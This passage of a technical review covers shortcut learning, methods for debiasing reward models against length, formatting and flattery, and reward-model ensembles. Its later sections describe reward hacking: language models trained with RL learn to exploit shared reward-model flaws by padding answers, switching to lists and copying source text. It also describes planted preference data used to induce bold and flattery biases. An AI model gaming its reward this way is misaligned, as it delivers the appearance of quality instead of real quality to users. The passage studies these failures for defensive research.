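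The same held-out loss can guide other choices, such as when to stop training, without the group labels that some other methods need for this. For ACE, it tracked test accuracy almost perfectly. For D-BAT and DivDis, it was reliable only when the mix rate suited the method. The loss on labelled data alone was misleading for ACE, because lower values tended to go with worse test results.

### Tests on six datasets

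Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on points in a grid, digits with clothing, digits with vehicles, and completely correlated versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They set the mix rate to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and ran each combination three times. They scored the methods by accuracy on the intended feature and the shortcut together, compared with standard training.

With a bound of 0.1, ACE did best of all the methods at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose, even though the loss was proper throughout. Accuracy probably fell because a loose bound lets the heads agree on too many inputs. With a bound of 0.5, ACE did best at every mix rate from 0.5 up and poorly below that. DivDis peaked at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, in line with Benoit and colleagues. ACE therefore still depends on the mix rate, but a suitable bound works over a range of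 mix rates instead of at a single value.

The comparison may somewhat understate D-BAT's performance. D-BAT trains its models one at a time, so Daniels and colleagues gave each model half the batch size and half as many passes. They also tuned the weight of every method's penalty at the datasets' default mix rates, which are typically close to 0.5 and far from the mix rate where D-BAT performs best.

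They also tested the methods on the ordinary Waterbirds dataset, where some labelled examples conflict with the shortcut. The table gives accuracy with the spread they report.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7 ± 2.9% | 63.1 ± 2.9% | 51.1 ± 10.2% |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4% | 68.7 ± 1.5% | 33.1 ± 23.4% |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2% | 72.9 ± 1.3% | 67.7 ± 8.1% |
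| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3% | 74.0 ± 3.6% | 53.9 ± 12.8% |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4% | 90.7 ± 1.1% | 70.9 ± 2.3% |

ACE's lead of 3.2 points over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is well within the spread. The difference is clearer in the background column, where ACE's other head reached 90.7%, almost 18 points above DivDis. ACE had separated the two features, while DivDis had one head for the bird and another that classified neither the bird nor the background well.

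None of these scores is high for Waterbirds. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from standard training tuned with group labels, and Lee and colleagues got 81.0% from DivDis tuned without group labels. Daniels and colleagues reused settings from their experiments with complete correlation, which may partly explain the difference. These results give no reason to prefer ACE to simple balancing when labelled conflicting examples are available.

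All of ACE's scores also depend on knowing which head learned which feature. Daniels and colleagues matched heads to features using the true labels of the test data, so the scores don't reflect the work of telling the heads apart. A few labels would probably be enough when the two heads are as distinct as those on Waterbirds.

ACE's developers name two fundamental limitations. ACE is sensitive to the choice of bound, and its heads can learn to disagree based on unrelated features while still fitting the labelled data. The second problem also affects D-BAT and DivDis. Penalising differences between the network's representations of labelled and unlabelled inputs might help, but the developers have not tested this with ACE.

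### Independent evidence and later work

The evidence for ACE seems to come only from its developers so far. Two of the ACE paper's six authors, Armstrong and Gorman, belong to Aligned AI, a company that partly funded the research. The paper describes the method as patent pending, as Fortune (2023) had reported two years earlier. Benoit and colleagues independently tested D-BAT and DivDis, but their study came before the ACE paper. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) is a broader comparison, but it does not test ACE either. All but one of its correction methods need group labels, and the exception is a different technique called CFKD.

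*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies methods that learn from several labelled datasets, called environments, and look for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. If the shortcut does not vary distinguishably between environments, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the intended features. Disagreement methods face the same problem when the unlabelled data has a mix rate of zero, and no choice of penalty can solve it.

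Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* that training by disagreement also takes a lot of compute. For this reason, Benoit and colleagues did not try D-BAT with 64 models.

Some researchers use disagreement for the easier task of detecting inputs unlike the training data. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) does this for images taken from the air or from space. During training, each image has a 30% chance of being blurred. The heads learn to classify clear images correctly and to give different answers on blurred ones, so disagreement on a new image can serve as a warning. It does not matter for this task which feature each head uses.

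## How can a biased model be used to debias a reward model?

A reward model scores one answer at a time, but developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Let r(x, y) be its score for answer y to prompt x. The margin, d, is the score of the answer people preferred minus the score of the one they rejected. Developers usually turn the margin into a probability with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons that gives the preferred answer a probability of σ(d), where σ is the sigmoid function. A margin of 0 means 50%, and a margin of 2 means 88%. The loss on a pair is

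−log σ(d) = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one.

This is the ordinary loss of a two-class classifier whose logit is d. A product of experts adds the logits of its two models, so a main model with the margin d_main and a biased model with the margin d_bias together give the preferred answer a probability of

σ(d_main + d_bias).

Suppose a biased model always scores the longer answer 2 points higher. If the main model starts by scoring both answers equally, the gradient is 0.12 on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and 0.88 on pairs where they preferred the shorter one.

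For measuring bias, it also matters that the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the loss.

### How strongly reward models favour length and formatting

Length is a fairly weak shortcut in the data that researchers often use. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used pairs from the AI company Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. People had preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The two ordinary reward models trained for the paper relied on length anyway. They ranked about 81% of pairs correctly when people preferred the longer answer. When people preferred the shorter one, accuracy was 56.9% for one model and 47.6%, worse than guessing, for the other.

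A reward model can favour longer answers even when the preferred answers in its training data are shorter on average. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on data in which the preferred answers averaged 623 tokens (words or pieces of words, including the prompt) and the rejected ones 707. On RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, its scores still had a correlation of 0.533 with length. Li, Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the standard training objective, but the bias may have come from the model they started with, a version of Llama 3.1 that had already been trained on human preferences.

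Formatting can be a much stronger shortcut. In another experiment, Li, Cheng and colleagues planted false preferences in a training set of about 71,600 pairs. In 0.7% of the pairs, the answers differed only in that one was in bold, and the bold one was labelled as better. In another 1.4%, an answer laid out as a list was labelled as better. An ordinary reward model trained on this data preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Without the planted pairs, the figures were 49.0% and 52.5%.

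The bold pairs probably have such a large effect, despite being a small part of the dataset, because the two answers in each pair differ only in their use of bold. The bold answer is preferred in every pair, so the model can lower its loss on them only by rewarding bold text.

Reinforcement learning can amplify a reward model's preference for longer text. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a model to summarise posts, with and without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Summaries averaged 51 in length with the penalty and 220 without it, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58% of the time.

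### A small expert to absorb length

Shen and colleagues were trying to correct the reward model itself, and adapted the product of experts to do so:

1. Start the main expert from a language model with 7 billion parameters that already follows instructions, and the biased expert from one with 560 million.
2. Add random noise to the biased expert's token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words of its input.
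3. Train both experts together on the preference data, with a higher learning rate for the biased expert.
4. Discard the biased expert, and use only the main expert's scores for reinforcement learning.

The noise obscures what the words mean but not how many there are, so the biased expert can still use the length of an answer without anyone having to specify that it should.

The table gives the average length of answers from three language models before and after reinforcement learning. The first number in each cell is for 4,608 prompts from Anthropic's dataset, and the second is for 2,304 prompts from a related set. The lengths are probably in characters, because Shen and colleagues capped answers at 512 tokens.

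| Language model | Before | Ordinary reward model | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 502 / 494 | 513 / 517 | 507 / 501 |
| LLaMA | 468 / 473 | 503 / 513 | 485 / 489 |
| Alpaca | 513 / 532 | 689 / 721 | 586 / 617 |

The product of experts prevented between 50% and 70% of the growth in answer length. When Shen and colleagues trained Alpaca on the biased expert's scores alone, its answers reached 684 and 713, almost as long as with the ordinary reward model. This is good evidence that the biased expert had learned to favour longer answers.

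The main expert still tended to give longer responses higher scores, though. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for the BLOOMZ reward model, from 0.28 to 0.22 for LLaMA and from 0.18 to 0.15 for Alpaca.

Human judges preferred the new method's answers to those from ordinary reinforcement learning 57.5% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figure was 59.6%. Against the model before any reinforcement learning, the new method's win rate with human judges was only 54.2%. Because this margin is smaller, ordinary reinforcement learning probably made the answers slightly worse, which makes it a weak baseline. The human judges also compared only a small number of answers.

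Shen and colleagues also claim that their method earns higher rewards with shorter answers. They scored every language model's answers with five reward models, and their method scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning in only 11 of 30 comparisons. One of the five, based on the model GPT-J, gave it the lower score every time. The lower scores don't show that its answers were worse, because reward models that favour length give lower scores to shorter answers.

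### What decides which expert learns the shortcut?

The formula for combining the experts cannot be right as published. It adds the logarithms of the two experts' rewards and applies a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. But a reward can be any number, and some of the average rewards that Shen and colleagues report are negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm.

Positive rewards would cause a different problem: the combined model could never give the preferred answer a probability above σ(1), or about 73%. The softmax gives each answer a value between 0 and 1, so the two values differ by at most 1, and the loss then puts this difference through a sigmoid. If r instead stands for the exponential of a score, the logarithm recovers the score, and the softmax over the two answers gives σ(d_main + d_bias) without the extra sigmoid. Shen and colleagues probably meant something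 like this, but the formula alone isn't enough to tell what their code computes.

Clark and colleagues froze the biased model first, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave it a loss of its own. Shen and colleagues train the biased and main experts jointly, and the only loss they describe is for the combination. That loss depends only on the sum of the two margins, so moving the whole preference for length from the biased expert to the main one would not change it. Differences in size, learning rate and noise therefore have to push length into the biased expert and quality into the main one.

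In a toy case, giving the biased expert a higher learning rate does little by itself to keep the length preference out of the main expert. Suppose both experts are linear, start at zero and detect length equally well. The loss has the same gradient with respect to each expert's margin, so each expert learns the length preference in proportion to its learning rate. Shen and colleagues write that the biased expert's rate is typically three times the main expert's, which would leave a quarter of the preference in the main expert. For their experiments, they list rates of 0.000008 for the biased expert and 0.000005 for the main expert, which would leave 5/13, or 38%. Real networks of different sizes will not divide the preference in exact proportion to their learning rates.

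The accuracy figures suggest that the division between the two experts was far from clean. In tests with BLOOMZ, the main expert ranked 67.5% of pairs correctly and the biased expert 66.6%. Always choosing the longer answer is right about 58% of the time on the similar data that Zhao and colleagues used, so the biased expert had probably learned much more than length. In another test, with models from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, the experts' accuracies were always within a point of each other. The main expert was only 0.6 points more accurate than an ordinary reward model.

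This is the problem of a biased model that learns more than the bias. It did less damage here than in the experiments by Sanh and colleagues, where a large frozen biased model ruined the main model. Perhaps joint training helps, because both experts learn about quality from the start, before either makes confident predictions.

### Predicting the reward from length alone

Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the biased model nothing but a number. Their method, FiMi-RM, dates from May 2025 and has three stages:

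1. Train an ordinary reward model, which will favour length.
2. Train a small network to predict that model's scores from the number of tokens in each answer.
3. Continue training the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty, which is the size of the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Switch between updating the reward model and updating the small network every eight steps.

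The small network cannot learn anything about quality except what length reveals. It also learns from the reward model's scores, whereas the biased model in a product of experts learns from people's choices. If the reward model drops one kind of length preference and adopts another, the small network can learn the new one in its next eight updates.

The network's ability to fit a curve mattered because the reward rose almost linearly with answer length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token steep enough to cancel the rise would therefore penalize long answers for a bias that the reward model doesn't have at those lengths.

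The table gives accuracy on the test pairs, split by which answer people preferred. The length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token. ODIN is an earlier method with two output heads, one for length and one for quality.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, longer preferred | Qwen2.5-7B, shorter preferred | Gemma2-9B, longer preferred | Gemma2-9B, shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
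| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM raised accuracy on the conflicting pairs, where people preferred the shorter answer, by 9 and 19 points. Accuracy over all pairs hardly changed, going from 70.1% to 69.8% for Qwen and from 66.4% to 67.3% for Gemma. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have seen no reason to use the method with Qwen.

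Zhao and colleagues tested the reward models by having a language model write eight answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. With FiMi-RM instead of an ordinary reward model, the average length of the chosen answers fell from 148 to 125 tokens for Qwen and from 179 to 123 for Gemma. Their win rate against answers from the starting model rose from 68.3% to 72.6% for Qwen and from 62.9% to 66.7% for Gemma. GPT-4 was the judge, with a statistical correction for its preference for long answers. Zhao and colleagues did not test FiMi-RM with full reinforcement learning, which puts more pressure on a reward model than choosing among eight answers does.

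### Removing information about length

DIR, a method Li, Cheng and colleagues proposed in December 2025, tries to remove length from the reward model's internal representation. They take the representation of the preferred answer just before the final score, subtract that of the rejected answer, and train a small classifier to predict from the difference which answer is longer. They then train the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss plus λ times a penalty on how well the classifier can predict this.

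The penalty is an upper estimate of mutual information, the measure of dependence that DivDis uses to keep its heads apart. For each pair, it takes the log-probability that the classifier gives to the true label and subtracts the average log-probability it gives to the labels of all the pairs in the batch. Suppose the preferred answer is the longer one in half of the pairs, and the classifier always gives the true label 80%. The penalty is then

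ln 0.8 − ½(ln 0.8 + ln 0.2) = 0.69.

If the classifier can only guess, the penalty is zero. (The printed loss has the opposite sign, which would reward the model for representing length more clearly, but the surrounding text describes a reduction.)

The effect looks small at first. The correlation between score and length on RM-Bench fell from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest value among the methods that Li, Cheng and colleagues compared. The share of the variation in scores explained by a linear relationship with length, which is the square of the correlation, fell from 28% to 22%.

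The language models trained on these scores improved more clearly. The comparison includes a rerun of Shen and colleagues' product of experts. The table shows results after reinforcement learning with three reward models. Skywork is a popular public reward model without length debiasing.

| Starting model and reward model | Average of nine benchmarks | MT-Bench, wins against starting model | AlpacaEval wins, corrected for length |
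|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Skywork | 63.3% | 51.3% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1, product of experts | 63.1% | 51.3% | 11.4% |
| Llama 3.1, DIR | 66.2% | 56.9% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3, Skywork | 56.9% | 49.4% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3, product of experts | 57.9% | 48.8% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3, DIR | 59.3% | 56.3% | 5.5% |

In the two columns that compare whole answers, the product of experts never did better than Skywork. This may be because the preferred answers in this training data were shorter on average. A biased expert that uses length might learn to prefer shorter answers, and the main expert would then compensate by favouring longer ones. Li, Cheng and colleagues also ran the rerun as a baseline for their own method. The MT-Bench percentages are all multiples of 1/160, so each is probably based on 160 judgements, which would make DIR's lead over the other two with Llama 3.1 nine judgements.

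DIR works for any shortcut that a developer can label. In the formatting experiment, it reduced the preference for bold answers from 89.0% to 51.2% and for lists from 92.5% to 52.0%, with the planted pairs still in the data. Li, Cheng and colleagues also added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to some training answers, so that it appeared in the preferred answer 70% of the time. When 80% of the data contained the sentence, an ordinary reward model correctly ranked 79.7% of the pairs whose rejected answer began with it, while DIR correctly ranked 86.2%. Penalising length and flattery together reduced both biases, but each by less than penalising it alone did.

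### Downweighting pairs that depend on style

The methods so far need a developer to name the shortcut or to build a model that will find it. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, instead measure how much the reward model's opinion of each pair depends on style. The method is from June 2026. Before training, simple rules produce edited copies of each preferred answer, for instance by removing bold text and headings, cutting repeated sentences or toning down confident phrases. During training, the method then works as follows:

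1. Compute the margin m between the preferred and the rejected answer.
2. Compute it again with each edited copy in place of the preferred answer.
3. Add the average change in the margin to a penalty for each copy that scores below the rejected answer. The sum is the sensitivity, s.
4. Multiply the pair's loss by max(0.1, 1 − s).

If the margin m is 1.2 and an edited copy gives 1.0, the sensitivity is 0.2 and the pair keeps 80% of its weight. If the copy gives −0.1, the sensitivity is 1.3 and the pair drops to the minimum weight of 0.1.

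Just Train Twice gives extra weight to an early model's mistakes, while DynaCF reduces the weight of pairs the model gets right for the wrong reason. In the earlier example with 950 aligned and 50 conflicting examples, if the weight of every aligned example fell to 0.1 and the conflicting ones kept theirs, the conflicting share of the total weight would rise from 5% to 50/145, or 34%. Upweighting the mistakes raised it to 41%, but downweighting never gives a mislabeled example more weight than it started with.

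That advantage could be large for preference data, where people often disagree. The ordinary Qwen reward model of Zhao and colleagues misranked 19.3% of pairs when people preferred the longer answer and 43.1% when they preferred the shorter one. If people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs, we estimate that the error set would hold about 29% of all pairs. Conflicting pairs, where people preferred the shorter answer, would make up 62% of the error set, compared with 42% of the whole data. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land rose much more, from 1.2% of the data to 19.1% of the error set. Mistakes are therefore a much poorer guide to the shortcut in preference data, and many of them are probably pairs on which another person would have chosen differently.

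A weakness of DynaCF's formula is that it can reduce the weight of pairs that could correct the reward model, such as those where people preferred a short, plain answer but the model prefers the long one. The penalty in step 3 applies whenever the edited copy scores below the rejected answer, even if the original did too, and these pairs will usually meet that condition.

RM-Bench divides its pairs by difficulty. On easy pairs, superficial cues usually point to the better answer, and on hard ones they mislead. The table gives accuracy for reward models built from two sizes of Qwen3.

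| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| 4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| 8B, ordinary | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| 8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model that ignored style should do about equally well on easy and hard pairs. The gap between the two fell from 50 points to 41 for the smaller model and from 41 to 36 for the larger one, so most of their reliance on style remained. On RewardBench 2, another test set, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger one 0.1.

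Sensitivity has to be measured repeatedly. When Liu, Miao and colleagues computed it only once, before training, overall accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 69.0% for the ordinary model. Computing it once after a short warm-up gave 67.7%, and recomputing it throughout training gave 73.1%. An untrained reward model has no settled preferences, so its reactions to edits are a poor predictor of which pairs will later cause trouble. With Just Train Twice, by contrast, frequently updating the error set was harmful. The difference may arise because DynaCF lowers a pair's weight again as soon as the model starts to rely on the pair's style.

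Scoring the edited copies increases training compute by 12% to 13%. The experiments test only the reward model, so it is unknown whether a language model trained on its scores would write less padding.

### A correlation of zero can hide a preference

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) introduces PRISM, a debiasing method that uses no biased model. PRISM computes several suspected shortcut features for every answer, including length, variety of vocabulary and a flattery score from GPT-4o, and adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. The first uses a kernel, a function that is close to 1 when two answers have similar shortcut features and close to 0 when they differ. PRISM subtracts up to 0.1 times the kernel from the margin, so pairs with similar features need a slightly larger margin. The second term penalises the squared correlation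 between the reward and each feature within a batch.

Most of the theory is about the kernel, but the kernel probably has little effect, because subtracting at most 0.1 from the margin can increase a pair's gradient by no more than a factor of exp(0.1), or about 10%. The correlation penalty probably accounts for most of the debiasing. Ye and colleagues report correlations near zero with length, tone and flattery on RM-Bench.

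This looks far better than DIR's 0.468, but removing the correlation hardly changed accuracy on hard pairs, where style misleads. PRISM scored 46.9% on those pairs and DIR scored 47.9%, while Skywork, which has the same Llama 3.1 base as PRISM, scored 46.6%. On easy pairs, PRISM scored 90.6%, DIR 88.9% and Skywork 89.0%.

The Bradley-Terry loss suggests why. It leaves the general level of the scores for each prompt free, while a correlation over many prompts depends on that level. Take two prompts with two answers each:

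| Prompt | Length of answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 0 |
| First | 100 | 1 |
| Second | 300 | −0.2 |
| Second | 350 | 0.8 |

The correlation between length and score is zero, yet the longer answer scores a full point higher both times. A reward model can satisfy a correlation penalty this way by lowering all its scores for prompts that call for long answers. The language model would still learn to write longer answers, because it controls only its answer, not the prompt. FiMi-RM has the same loophole because it also penalises a correlation over whole batches. However, its gains on pairs where the shorter answer is preferred show that it did more than shift scores between prompts. A better measure would compare answers to the same prompt. RM-Bench's hard pairs do this, but they mix length with other aspects of style, such as formatting.

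### When length is a sign of quality

The main objection to all these methods is that people often have good reasons to prefer a longer answer. A full explanation with evidence takes more words than a vague one, and sometimes the user asks for detail. Zhao and colleagues accept this and leave open whether the right correlation between reward and length is zero.

Forcing the correlation to zero can turn a preference for length into a preference for brevity. Suppose quality q and length ℓ are both measured in standard deviations from their averages, with a true correlation of 0.3. An ideal reward would be q. The closest reward with no correlation to length is

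q − 0.3ℓ.

When two answers are equally good, the one that is a standard deviation longer now scores 0.3 points lower. The reward still has a correlation of 0.95 with quality, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely show this length penalty. But a language model trained on the reward would earn more by leaving out words, until the loss in quality outweighed the bonus for brevity.

Each method can overcorrect in a different way. A product of experts can overcorrect if the biased expert is overconfident about length. PRISM's list of features to decorrelate includes a GPT-4o rating of how helpful the answer is, which is close to what a reward model should measure. Ye and colleagues keep the penalty's weight at 0.1 or below, which may be why including this rating did no visible harm. For ordinary chat, DynaCF accepts an edit if it keeps at least 55% of the tokens, so an edit could remove useful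 content. The reward model would then be right to lower its score, but DynaCF would treat the pair as evidence of a shortcut.

DIR's setting λ controls the strength of the correction, and the right value is hard to choose. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 47.9% to 64.4% and lowered it on easy pairs from 88.9% to 74.9%. (Some overall scores in the same table don't match their parts, so only the large changes are worth relying on.) This brought the two accuracies much closer together, and one would expect them to be equal in a model that ignores style. But accuracy on RewardBench dropped sharply, so Li, Cheng and colleagues call this overcorrection and use λ = 1. Whether they are right depends on how often the better answers in RewardBench are also the longer ones. If they often are, a reward model would score lower there for losing the shortcut as well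 as for losing real information.

The right amount of correction probably also depends on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier method, ALBM, that analyses each prompt and adjusts the reward to suit it. In the comparison by Li, Cheng and colleagues, ALBM had the second-highest benchmark average with Llama 3.1, at 63.9%. To find out how much preference for length a reward model should keep, people would have to compare, for many kinds of prompt, answers that differ in length but are otherwise as similar as possible. The human judges in the study by Shen and colleagues compared answers from differently trained language models, so we cannot use their votes to separate the effect of length from the effects of other differences between the answers.

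## Do ensembles of reward models expose the shortcuts they share?

Developers can train several reward models instead of one to average out errors or to find competing explanations of people's preferences. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes, because an answer that one model overrates will probably not get too high a score from the rest. Competing explanations arise because preference data may fit both "people like thorough answers" and "people like long answers". If the models split between the two, developers can see that they need to choose. But if every model has learned the same shortcut, such as favoring long answers, averaging will not correct it.

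### Averaging out independent errors

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested averaging with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They treated its ratings as the true measure of quality and used it to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They then trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, all starting from the same pretrained language model. The five differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. In some runs, the researchers also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

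They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table shows the score each rule gives to an answer that deserves a 1.

| Scores from the five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If one model overrates the answer, the two cautious rules cancel the error. If all five overrate it, no rule helps.

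In the main test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the ensemble picked the one with the highest combined score. The true judge's score for the chosen answers ended about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher (70% in the paper's abstract) when they were noisy. Choosing from more answers eventually lowered the true score when the ensemble combined scores by their mean and the labels were noisy, but never did so under the cautious rules.

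Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced the damage from over-training but prevented it only when Coste and colleagues also penalised the language model for moving away from its starting point. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough with these rules. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the weight had to be 0.2, which lowered the final quality considerably.

These results provide little evidence about shared shortcuts. Randomly flipped labels follow no pattern, so each model probably fits them in its own way, and averaging removes that kind of error well. Averaging would not remove a preference for padding that all the models shared. The true judge was itself a reward model trained on human preferences, so it may have favoured long answers too, and the experiment would then have counted padding as an improvement.

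### Different seeds, same flaws

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and made the ensemble's members differ more. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

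The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, so they were more likely to overrate the same answers.

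Combining the scores takes care because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the overall level of each model's scores. Suppose one model scores two answers 0 and 1, while another prefers the first answer and scores them 10 and 9. A worst-case rule takes the lowest score for each answer, which gives 0 and 1, the same as the first model. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero. The two models would then give about (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and the worst-case rule would produce a tie.

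Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to choose among several summaries. Summaries chosen by averaging the scores of five models with different pretraining seeds beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of their errors. They therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data, as a judge. Its ratings were also higher for the ensembles, but after reinforcement learning they showed more cases in which further training had made the answers worse.

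Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds still had flaws that reinforcement learning could exploit. On a task that rewarded helpful answers, about half of the trained language model's answers became lists. This happened whether the model trained on the average of the ensemble's five members or on any one of three members alone. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied about twice as much of the original text, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than those they rejected. On a task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with few claims is less likely to contain an error.

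The lists would have been hard to predict from the preference data, because about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers had that format. Only three members led to lists this often, so a more cautious rule than averaging might have helped. It would not have helped with length, which grew substantially whichever member was used.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement within an ensemble indicates uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but poorly far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the language model's answers far from that data, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Ordinary ensembles of image classifiers similarly share shortcuts.

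Coste and colleagues used the weaker kind of ensemble, in which all five members start from the same pretrained model, but still concluded that cautious scoring practically eliminates the problem when choosing among answers. The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference from the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preferences and looked for specific flaws in the answers.

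### What disagreement cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic behind shared flaws. A judge here means a reward model, or a language model that scores answers. Write the error of judge j on an answer as

eⱼ = c + uⱼ,

where c is common to all the judges and uⱼ is particular to one. Averaging shrinks the individual parts but leaves c unchanged. Disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, depends only on the individual parts, because c moves every score by the same amount.

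Suppose there are J judges, each error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. If the judges' scores are on a common scale, then

variance of the average error = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The table gives both for five judges with σ² = 1. The last column is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same error variance.

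| Correlation of errors | Variance of average error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The middle two columns always add up to σ², so for judges of a given accuracy, low disagreement goes with a *less* reliable average. Developers could subtract the disagreement from σ² to find the remaining error, but they can't calculate σ² from the scores alone. If five judges all rate a long answer 2 points above a short one, the long answer may be 2 points better, or all five may be wrong by 2 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so developers need outside evidence, such as a human check or a problem with a known answer.

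Searching for high scores makes the error larger because it favours answers that the judges overrate. If the judges' average error is normally distributed with variance v, the score of the highest-scoring of K answers exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any constant offset. With 32 answers, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, this limit is 2.04 points for five judges and would fall only to 1.86 with an unlimited number.

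Real judges can be at least this closely correlated. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models from three model families were worth about 1.5 independent ones. They also had five reward models choose from 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, 44 of which had at least one correct answer. The best single reward model, selected on separate data, chose a correct answer for 9 problems. Choosing by the average of all five scores gave 12, and choosing by the lowest of the five gave 13, a difference too small to favour either rule. The language model that wrote the answers was small and solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so these counts may not carry over to stronger models.

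Afrin and Shihab also used disagreement to select training data. They trained a language model directly on preference pairs, using either the prompts on which the judges disagreed most or random prompts. In three paired runs, selection by disagreement changed a separate judge's score by +0.035, +0.033 and +0.002. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the result neither shows nor rules out a benefit. Their randomisation test could not have been significant, because with three pairs its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25.

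A larger version of this experiment would still not remove the errors the judges share, because their own average decided which answer in each pair was better. DivDis instead has a person label the inputs on which the heads disagree, which adds information from outside the ensemble.

Some reward ensembles do aim for diversity. Zhai and colleagues (2023), cited by Eisenstein and colleagues, built "diverse" ensembles using low-rank adaptation, which trains small additions to one pretrained model. But the members still share their pretraining, and the ensembles are meant to penalise answers whose reward is uncertain, not to let developers choose between interpretations of the reward.

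### Two readings of a reward in CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the right end during training, "go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward. This is complete correlation, with a reward instead of a class label.

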